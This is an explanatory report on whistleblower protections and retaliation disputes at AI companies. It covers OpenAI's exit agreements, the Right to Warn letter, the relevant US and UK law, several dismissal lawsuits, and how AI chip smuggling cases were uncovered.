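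A person who drafts such agreements for a living told Mowshowitz that anyone who receives equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but called a seven-day deadline highly unusual. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to shares people had already earned was "egregious and unusual," Business Insider reported.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he risked the money mainly to keep the right to criticise the company.

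### The company's reversal and the complaints that followed

Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then published incorporation papers for the company that holds OpenAI's equity. The papers, which Altman had signed in April 2023, gave that company sweeping powers over employees' shares. His signature does not prove that he read every clause, but OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, and its chief operating officer was still signing exit papers with similar language on 29 April.

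On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most past employees from their promise not to criticise it. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, under which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Mowshowitz pointed out that the message did not mention tender offers, so anyone who still held shares had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

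On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them came from OpenAI, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to stop interfering with people's vested equity because of such criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

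The signatories' most ambitious request was that companies not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that staff should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with the anonymous process if an adequate one exists.

In July anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about a complaint they had filed against OpenAI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, they asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward.

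In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked how many OpenAI employees had requested permission to report the company since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Employees who have to ask permission reveal to the company that they plan to report it. The SEC does not usually disclose whether it is investigating a complaint. OpenAI has since stopped requiring people to sign agreements to keep their equity, according to The Information.

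### The dispute at Google DeepMind

A similar dispute became public in November 2026. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that some Google DeepMind employees in London have contracts forbidding them to criticise Google even after they leave. The Post saw one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

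Google says it does not enforce the clause against former employees and has changed its contracts for new hires. It has not changed existing contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion about the clause.

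Google does not appear to have threatened anyone's vested shares, so the pressure is milder than it was at OpenAI. But Google's assurance covers only former employees, who have to trust that the company will not withdraw it. Current employees who criticise the company are still breaking their contracts.

### How an unenforceable term can still silence people

One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be to "intimidate people". A clause can have that effect whether or not Google intended it. Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit could discourage whistleblowers even if the company would probably lose.

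Suppose an employee has $2 million in equity and thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would let the company take it. Her expected loss from speaking out is $200,000 plus legal fees, and she gains nothing personally. A cautious person might stay silent even if the chance were much lower.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Former OpenAI staff who had signed could not warn colleagues about the agreement, so each departing employee faced the seven-day deadline with little idea of what others had done. Outsiders could not tell whether former employees stayed silent because they were content or because they had signed.

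### What the law forbids companies to put in these agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations, although it knew of no employee the statement had stopped from coming forward. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required people to give up whistleblower awards.

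The rule does not help an employee who wants to tell another agency that a model is dangerous, unless investors have been misled and she also reports to the SEC.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to federal, state or local officials to report suspected lawbreaking. An employee can also use a trade secret in a retaliation lawsuit if she files the documents containing it under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer whose agreement with an employee leaves it out cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the act.

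The immunity protects against claims under trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts let the case continue because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

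State laws can permit wider disclosure. California bars employers from using non-disparagement terms to stop workers from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, and the rule covers more than reports to officials. California also requires employers to give departing workers at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, a minimum that OpenAI's seven-day deadline would have roughly met. Washington State voids agreements that stop workers from discussing certain illegal conduct, including conduct that violates a clear mandate of public policy.

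None of these US rules clearly protects a researcher who gives a newspaper confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law. California's rule comes closest, but it covers unlawful acts "in the workplace". Such a danger is not an unlawful act, and even a company's false public statement about safety may not count as an act in the workplace.

British law may give DeepMind staff in London more freedom than their contracts suggest. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a report that someone's health or safety is in danger. It sometimes protects disclosures to the press, for example if the worker has already told her employer and going public is reasonable. General criticism, such as saying that Google is developing AI too fast, would probably not qualify.

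The UK government plans further limits on confidentiality agreements to protect victims of crime and workplace harassment. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, wants the limits to also protect people with concerns about AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

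### What companies' own policies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. In the survey reported in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic has since published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had campaigned for companies to publish their policies, and The Information reports that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

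In its current policy, issued on 12 January, OpenAI (2026) promises more than the law requires. The policy covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects good-faith concerns about harm from OpenAI's technology even if nobody has broken a law. Staff may report to an outside authority without telling the company, or use an anonymous reporting line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In retaliation cases, it may check on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

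The policy does not extend this freedom to disclosures to journalists. It lists media leaks as misconduct and treats taking documents outside the company's systems as theft unless the law protects it. An appendix for the EU states that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure.

OpenAI also handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. It reviews whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, rather than opening a formal investigation. If a researcher thinks a planned release is reckless, but the responsible executives have read the test results and approved it, reviewers could conclude that the process worked and leave the decision alone.

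AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. Its main remaining doubt is whether an employee could enforce the policy's promises in court. A policy normally creates no legal right unless the company clearly says so, and US employment contracts often state that employment is at will. An employee fired for a report that only the policy protects might therefore have no claim. AIWI also found no way to appeal and no mention of the monthly updates that SB 53 requires during an investigation. The company must provide those updates anyway, but an employee who relies on the policy would not know to ask for them.

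### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A rival could copy a training method, and a criminal could use a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand important technical secrets to competitors. OpenAI argues that safety questions take a lot of context to judge and are often best settled in ordinary working discussions. Researchers might debate less openly if they expected their remarks to reach the press.

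These reasons justify confidentiality agreements much better than non-disparagement agreements. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter accepted that companies may protect trade secrets. But OpenAI's exit papers also restricted criticism based on public facts, and restricting such criticism doesn't protect any secrets from rivals or criminals.

The harder cases involve a document that contains both the secret and the warning, such as test results showing exactly how a model can help build a weapon. A confidential report to a government agency could deal with most of these cases, if the agency has staff who can understand the results and keep them secure.

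### Further costs of speaking out

Many employment contracts contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Sayidali and colleagues write that companies use these clauses to keep disputes out of view. Sarbanes-Oxley voids the clauses for claims brought under it, and Grassley's bill would do the same. An employee whose only claim is under California law may have to arbitrate, because federal arbitration law overrides most state attempts to forbid such clauses.

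An employee who leaves also normally loses unvested shares, which they would have earned by staying. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He had been there four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He left by choice and had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so this was not retaliation. But a company can impose the same loss by dismissing an employee, without cancelling any vested shares.

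Foreign staff who lose their job may also lose their right to stay in the country. US immigration rules normally give someone on an H-1B work visa up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave, and a retaliation claim usually takes far longer to resolve.

A researcher who wants to keep working on the most capable models has few other employers to choose from, and people move between them. Coxon had come to Anthropic from OpenAI, and Neel Nanda, who signed the Right to Warn letter while at Google DeepMind, had previously worked at Anthropic. If a manager has a poor opinion of a former employee, interviewers at the next company she applies to could easily hear about it.

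### What one dismissal could cost

Suppose an engineer earns $280,000 a year in salary and another $280,000 in shares, close to the median pay at Anthropic that Gitau and colleagues cite. The company dismisses her with two years of shares still unvested. She is out of work for nine months and spends $120,000 on a lawyer. This example assumes a constant share price, ignores taxes, and counts salary and share losses over the two years after her dismissal.

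| Loss | She finds an equivalent job | She leaves the industry for a $200,000 job without shares |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $210,000 | $310,000 |
| Shares | $210,000 | $560,000 |
| Legal costs | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $540,000 | $990,000 |

If other AI companies will not hire her, her loss rises by $450,000. If the shares double in value after her dismissal, the loss in the second column rises to $1.55 million.

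Now suppose she has had to leave the industry, and the company offers her $70,000 to drop her claim and sign a non-disparagement agreement. If she sues and wins under a law that doubles back pay but does not cover shares, she would receive $620,000 plus her $120,000 in legal costs, for a total of $740,000, not counting interest or the value of getting her job back. If she loses, she would be left with the $120,000 in legal costs.

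On these figures, suing is worth more on average than signing only if her chance of winning is above about 26%. A lawyer who took the case for a share of the award would reduce her risk. Without such a lawyer, even an engineer with a 30% chance might reasonably take the $70,000, and the public would not hear her criticism.

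## Dismissals at AI companies that led to retaliation claims

Some dismissed employees have sued. Devin Kim sued xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, Robert Gruendel sued the robot maker Figure AI, and Attaullah Baig sued Meta. Ryan Beiermeister and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed, have disputed the company's reasons in the press but do not appear to have sued. No court appears to have decided whether any of the five dismissals was retaliation, so most of the detail comes from the employees' accounts or from people who spoke to reporters.

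### Devin Kim's case against xAI and SpaceX

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its first employees in post-training, which refines a model after its initial training. The company promoted him to a leadership position within months, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the lawsuit.

Kim alleges that during one project he discovered that Grok tended to favour some racial groups over others, and that he told his supervisors about this in several reports. He says he also worried that Grok could help users make bombs or biological weapons. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) lists misinformation among the other risks he says he raised.

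Kim's supervisor was xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. According to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, Kim alleges that Ba was dismissive, ignored safety instructions from Elon Musk, and said "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present on safety to xAI's leaders.

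Kim sued in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, was due to sell shares to the public. Neither company nor Ba immediately answered reporters' questions, so xAI's explanation for the dismissal was not public when the case began. The court does not appear to have ruled on any part of the case since.

Kim says he lost equity because of the dismissal. Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, a law firm that represents employees, explains in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* (2026) that a worker can claim the value of such shares as damages. Kim also wants punitive damages and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully. If he wins, the value of the shares could be hard to determine, because xAI was a private company when he left and has since merged with a much larger one.

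SpaceX may argue that it does not belong in the case. It merged with xAI in early 2026, months after Kim's dismissal, and a parent company is not automatically liable for its subsidiary's actions. Ba left around the time of the merger, and by June every other founder except Musk had left too. Much of the testimony about why Kim lost his job may therefore come from people who no longer work for xAI.

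### Why Kim has to name laws that xAI may have broken

Under California's Labor Code 1102.5, Kim's case depends first on whether he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation of law, not on whether Grok was dangerous. Blumenthal Nordrehaug describe the section as also covering threats to public health or safety, but its text does not cover them.

Kim's lawyers have to show that he reported a violation, not just a danger, which explains some odd phrasing in the complaint. They write that he complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", and that he believed this neglect was itself unlawful. In *Love v. Motion Industries* (2004), a federal court in California required an employee to identify a statute, rule or regulation that the conduct he reported might have violated. The employee does not have to cite it in his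 original report, but his lawyers have to find one by the time he sues.

Laws that require intent or knowledge can be hard to apply to a chatbot. A customer who sues a business for racial discrimination under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act generally has to prove that the business meant to discriminate. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to build a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans one. A company that releases a chatbot with weak safeguards may have neither the intent nor the knowledge.

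Kim needs a reasonable belief, not proof, that xAI broke either law, and courts do not expect engineers to analyse statutes as lawyers would. The discrimination warning is probably the safer basis for his claim, since most people know that racial discrimination by a business can be illegal and he says he saw it in Grok's behaviour. His fear about weapons, by contrast, concerned what users might later do with the model.

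xAI could also say that Kim was predicting violations, whereas section 1102.5 protects reports of violations. The words "would commit" in his own complaint invite that argument. He can answer that Grok was already discriminating. He can also rely on a clause that forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes an employee "may disclose" a violation, which could cover the presentation he never gave. It should not matter if Ba already knew about the problems. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a report can be protected even when the person who receives it knows the facts already.

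Kim's other claim, for wrongful discharge, similarly requires that the dismissal violated a fundamental public policy, which in California has to come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector said his employer had dismissed him for objecting when it shipped aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The state's supreme court let him sue because federal aviation rules covered the safety of such parts. In September 2025 there was no comparable set of rules for a chatbot's answers.

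The two claims also have different standards of proof. The contributing-factor test applies to retaliation, but for wrongful discharge Kim must show that the report was a substantial reason for the dismissal. If he made a protected report in the 90 days before he lost his job, the presumption of retaliation would help his retaliation claim.

### What SB 53 might have changed for Kim

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Kim lost his job, so he cannot use its whistleblower section. Even if the law had been in force, it might have helped with only part of his case. A warning that Grok could give expert help with a biological weapon is close to the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but warnings about racial bias or misinformation are not. xAI could also have argued that the section did not cover Kim because he led work on research tools and was not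 responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The new duties in SB 53 might have helped him more than its whistleblower section, because he could have reported a breach of them under section 1102.5 whatever his job was. An engineer who gives the same warnings today is more likely to be able to identify a law that the company may have broken.

Kim's lawyers also call his concerns "remarkably prescient", citing events after he left. Grok users created sexualised images of real people without their consent, which caused an international outcry, and in January xAI said it had disabled this ability. The episode makes it harder to portray Kim as an alarmist, but he says he reported different harms, and it is little evidence of why Ba dismissed him months earlier.

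### Robert Gruendel's suit against Figure AI

Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. He sued the company in federal court in November 2025 (*Gruendel v. Figure AI*), alleging that he had warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He says a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure dismissed him in September 2025, within days of what he describes as his most direct and best documented complaints.

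Gruendel could link danger to law more easily than Kim could. A robot that can injure the staff working beside it may fall under workplace safety rules, which long predate modern AI. He also alleges that Figure showed prospective investors a safety plan and gutted it after they invested, which he told the company might look like fraud. This gives him a second kind of unlawful conduct to point to, even if the robots met every safety rule.

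Figure's reason for the dismissal is also disputed. Gruendel says the company told him that its business direction had changed. After he sued, Figure told reporters that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. If both accounts of what Figure said are accurate, its stated reason changed, which would support Gruendel's case. Figure could reply that the two reasons are compatible, for example if the new direction needed skills he did not have. Like Kim's, Gruendel's allegations come from a complaint, and no court has tested them yet.

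### Attaullah Baig's route through securities law

Baig's case concerns data security at Meta's WhatsApp, not AI, but he brought his claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which employees of any listed company that develops AI can also use.

Baig says he found serious security failures soon after joining WhatsApp in 2021. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers were taking over some 100,000 accounts a day. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) sets out the steps he says he took:

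| Date | Event, according to Baig |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | He writes to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and its general counsel, alleging that the central security team had falsified reports |
| November 2024 | He reports to the SEC that Meta has not told investors about material security risks |
| December 2024 | He tells Zuckerberg about the SEC report and about growing retaliation |
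| January 2025 | He tells Meta that he has complained of retaliation to OSHA |
| February 2025 | Meta dismisses him, citing poor performance |
| September 2025 | He sues Meta and Zuckerberg in federal court in California |

Baig's Sarbanes-Oxley claim depends on the link between the security failures and investors, because poor security is not itself on the list of subjects that the law covers. Baig also alleges that Meta breached the privacy order that the Federal Trade Commission imposed in 2020 along with a $5 billion penalty, but such a breach is not on the list either. If the security failures were serious enough to matter to shareholders and Meta hid them, he was reporting a possible breach of securities rules. He had already said so in his letter of January 2024, more than a year before his dismissal. That puts him in a stronger position than an employee who reports the same failures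 as a purely technical matter and raises the harm to shareholders only after being dismissed.

WhatsApp's spokespeople say that Baig performed poorly and has distorted the facts. They also deny his claim that he was head of security, and describe him as a lower-level engineering manager with several directors above him. Baig's lawyer gave reporters emails in which Meta employees call him head of security. The dispute affects his credibility more than his legal rights, because Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of every rank.

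Meta also says the Labor Department dismissed Baig's retaliation complaint. Baig says more than 180 days passed without a final decision, which entitles him to take the case to court. Both claims can be true, because when OSHA dismisses a complaint, the worker can object and ask for a hearing before a judge in the department, and OSHA's dismissal is then not the department's final decision. If the case goes to federal court, the court considers the evidence afresh, and OSHA's dismissal does not bind it.

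Baig might also have qualified for double back pay under the Dodd-Frank Act, because he reported to the SEC about three months before Meta dismissed him. The claims Bloomberg Government describes are based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which he is seeking his job back, lost pay and compensation for emotional distress.

Kim could not have used this route when xAI dismissed him, because neither xAI nor SpaceX had publicly traded shares. A SpaceX stock market listing extends Sarbanes-Oxley to xAI's staff. An xAI researcher who shared Kim's concerns would then have a reason to ask whether investors know about them.

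### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister was a vice president at OpenAI who led product policy, the team that writes the rules for using the company's products. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based partly on unnamed sources, that Beiermeister had told colleagues she opposed a plan to allow sexually explicit conversations in ChatGPT. She also reportedly thought OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers.

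OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026 after she had been on leave. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called that allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, say that almost nobody can prove a dismissal like this was retaliation. Ruling retaliation out is just as hard for an outsider. OpenAI's personnel files hold the most useful evidence: when the male colleague complained, who knew about Beiermeister's objections at that point, and how the company had treated other managers accused of the same thing. The company has good reasons to keep such files confidential, including the colleague's privacy. A lawsuit could force it to hand them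 over, but Beiermeister does not appear to have filed one.

She might struggle to find a law that supports a retaliation claim. SB 53 had just taken effect, but explicit conversations between a chatbot and adults are not a catastrophic risk under that law. Child sexual abuse material is illegal, so a warning that OpenAI's products were producing or spreading it could qualify under section 1102.5. She would have to show that she warned a supervisor or someone with the authority to investigate, but the press reports mention only colleagues.

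OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). That suggests her opposition was reasonable, but it could help either side in a lawsuit. If other employees objected just as strongly and kept their jobs, OpenAI could cite that as evidence that it did not punish people for objecting.

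OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of its safety teams, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported at the time that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous autumn. Office politics is therefore another possible motive, and whistleblower law does not forbid it.

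On a podcast in June 2024, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security and had received a formal warning from human resources after raising the matter with the board. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he also said the company had questioned him about his team's loyalty. In remarks quoted by NDTV, he said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He denies that it contained sensitive information. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

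He admits sending the document but disputes that it was a leak, and he says OpenAI told him that his warning to the board was a reason for dismissing him. If he could prove that, he would have direct evidence of motive, which most dismissed employees lack. That evidence would still be of little use unless a statute protected the warning. Section 1102.5 was a doubtful basis for a claim because poor security at a private AI company was not clearly illegal in 2024. Senator Grassley's bill would probably have covered the warning, but not sending a document to outside researchers, so OpenAI could still have tried to prove that it would have dismissed him just for sending the document.

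### Resigning in order to speak

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who gave up his unvested shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026, had no dismissal to contest. He warned about the dangers of AI by resigning, which drew attention to the warning. Resigning can work for an employee who is concerned about the whole industry and has no particular violation to report. It also avoids a dispute over whether the employee reported to a recipient listed in a statute.

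An employee who resigns usually gives up any retaliation claim over the loss of the job. In *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that a resignation counts as a dismissal only if the employer deliberately created or knowingly allowed conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had to leave. Disagreement with a company's strategy falls far short of that standard. The company also loses an internal critic, who no longer sees new test results and is still bound by confidentiality.

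### How the dismissals compare

| Employee and company | Timing of the dismissal | Company's stated reason | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, xAI | Days before a planned safety presentation | None public when he sued | California retaliation and wrongful discharge law |
| Gruendel, Figure AI | Days after his most detailed complaints | Poor performance; he says it first cited a change in direction | California law, in federal court |
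| Baig, Meta | Within two months of telling Zuckerberg about his SEC report | Poor performance | Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI | Weeks after her objections, according to Sayidali and colleagues | Sexual discrimination | No known lawsuit |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | After a formal warning that he links to his memo | Leaking | No known lawsuit |

Courts count a short gap between a complaint and a dismissal as evidence of retaliation, but it is weaker evidence when the employee complained often. Kim says he warned xAI repeatedly, so a dismissal on almost any date would have come soon after a warning, and xAI can ask why it promoted him and kept him for so long. The planned presentation is stronger evidence because it would give Ba a reason to act that month. Kim would still have to show that Ba knew about the presentation and had not already decided to dismiss him.

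An employer could similarly argue that Baig saw his dismissal coming and hurried to file a complaint so that the dismissal would look like retaliation. His letter of January 2024 is some evidence against this, because he sent it 13 months before he lost his job. Performance reviews from before the letter would be better evidence.

Employees also need different evidence depending on the stated reason for dismissal. Old reviews and comparisons with colleagues can help an employee accused of poor performance. An accusation of misconduct often concerns a single event with few witnesses, and it can damage the employee's reputation whether or not it is true. In Aschenbrenner's case, the alleged misconduct was sharing information about safety. An employer in such a case can admit that it dismissed someone for a disclosure but deny that the law protected that disclosure.

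None of the three lawsuits relies on a law written for AI. Gruendel's claim involves physical danger and Baig's involves misled investors, and long-standing laws address both. Kim's claim has the weakest support in existing law, although he warned about weapons, potentially the worst harm of the three.

### What public cases leave out

These cases are good evidence of how a dispute develops and where a claim can fail, but they show almost nothing about how often AI companies retaliate. The five public disputes over about two years could have come from ten serious warnings or from a thousand, and the employer may turn out to be right in some of them.

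A list like this omits employees who stay silent or settle privately. Others take their claims to arbitration, where the public may learn of them only by accident. One such claim became public because xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets and accused a former finance executive of leaving xAI as part of a corrupt bargain. In its answer to that lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) alleged that the executive had left over unlawful activity at xAI and had filed a demand for arbitration. OpenAI was xAI's opponent in the case and had a strong incentive to present xAI badly, so its account does not establish whether the executive's claim is true.

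The five people in these cases are not typical employees. All held, or say they held, senior or specialist posts, and some had other prospects. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, shortly before he sued. Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay on the future of AI two months after his dismissal and later started a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). A junior engineer on a work visa would be less likely to find a lawyer or interest a reporter, so these two careers don't show how dismissal usually affects employees.

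Counts of whistleblowers at a single company are similarly misleading. Baig's lawyer said she could not think of another company with as many whistleblowers as Meta. But Meta has many times more employees than a typical AI laboratory, so it could have the most whistleblowers even if it treated each of them better than its rivals treated theirs.

Warnings that a company accepts are the hardest to find, because nobody has a reason to sue when a manager fixes the problem. OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode is a partial exception, since the press reported that the company made it in response to staff objections. Most of those employees remain unnamed, however, and the press covered only Beiermeister's dismissal as a story about retaliation.

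## How chip smuggling cases came to light

Dozens of people packed, relabelled, sold or inspected hardware in the known AI chip smuggling cases, but very few are known to have reported it. Police in Singapore opened a case after an anonymous tip, and a representative of a US logistics company told agents about a New Jersey warehouse that held smuggled Nvidia chips. In other cases, engineers at an independent laboratory discovered that Huawei had obtained chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Taiwanese customs officers stopped a shipment of servers. Prosecutors have not said publicly what started the investigation in the largest US case, which concerns $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers.

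### The warehouse in New Jersey

Alan Hao Hsu's Texas company, Hao Global, bought Nvidia chips for customers in China. In October 2024 it paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 baseboards (circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips), according to The Wire China. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) reported that he and his company have pleaded guilty to smuggling chips worth at least $160 million.

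Some of Hsu's chips passed through a US logistics company that stored freight for a Chinese client. The client's orders gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork normally includes. Whenever a shipment arrived, the client sent "engineers" to test it. A representative of the logistics company watched them at least once, saw that everything was marked "Nvidia", and took photographs.

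According to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's affidavit, investigators received information about the pallets on 10 May 2025 and interviewed the representative that day. The representative said that 14 pallets were in the New Jersey warehouse, that 26 more were on the way, and that two engineers would arrive on 12 May. When the engineers came, an undercover agent saw them cover Nvidia's labels with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. One of them told him the relabelling was for "export purposes". BIS then removed more than $30 million worth of hardware.

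Mike Huneke, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *China-Linked AI Chip Smuggling Network* (2025), credited the operation to a logistics employee "speaking up". O'Neill, however, does not name the source of the information or say who made first contact, so the representative may have called BIS or may have answered questions when agents arrived. Either way, the agents probably needed the representative's help to know when to send someone.

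Other people knew more than the representative did. One of the engineers told agents that he had relabelled chips four or five times for Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman. Gong never explained why, but the engineer suspected "it was not a good thing" and had seen videos about the export ban. He was in the country illegally and took his pay in cash or by check. He had helped with the scheme himself, and if he had called BIS, he could have lost his income and his chance of staying in the United States.

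Staff at a Virginia IT company were also involved. After BIS took the chips, the smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered him $1 million for their return. Benlin Yuan, the company's president, allegedly arranged for six people to inspect the goods before the payment, and at least four of them were his employees. In *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a second BIS agent describes another employee, who had removed Nvidia labels from a separate batch and later became a cooperating witness. Agents approached the witness, who was applying for permanent residence at the time and received neither money nor leniency for cooperating.

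### What happened to the people who helped

Neither agent mentions whether the representative or the witness kept their job. Both may have had better legal protection than the shipping clerk in Texas because of where they probably worked. New Jersey protects employees who give information to a public body investigating lawbreaking by their employer or by a company it does business with. Virginia protects employees who take part in an investigation at the request of law enforcement. Neither law requires the employee to have contacted the authorities first.

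The representative may have had more to fear from the client than from the employer. After the chips disappeared, members of a group chat run for the Hong Kong buyer pressed one of the engineers to find out who had ordered the removal. They asked for surveillance footage, call records, and details of the trucks and drivers. Another company sent the warehouse's owner a legal demand for the goods. If the client had worked out who had talked and cancelled its contract, the logistics company would have had no claim under employment law, though it might have had one under an EU country's whistleblower law.

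The smugglers' belief that the agent was a thief probably drew suspicion away from the representative until BIS openly detained the goods on 28 May. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, officers arrested Yuan on 28 November and Gong on 3 December. The affidavits withhold the names of the representative and the witness, but Yuan could probably recognise an employee from the actions described.

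### The anonymous tip in Singapore

K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that an anonymous tip had prompted Singapore's investigation. Police and customs officers had searched 22 places in February and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three of them with fraud. The case concerns servers that Dell and Supermicro supplied to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. Prosecutors valued the transactions at about $390 million. Shanmugam said the servers may have contained Nvidia chips and that Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

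The defendants are charged with lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers. Singapore does not directly enforce other countries' export controls, but deceiving a supplier is a crime under Singaporean law, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A sales clerk who saw a false end-user statement could therefore have given the police useful evidence without knowing where the servers went.

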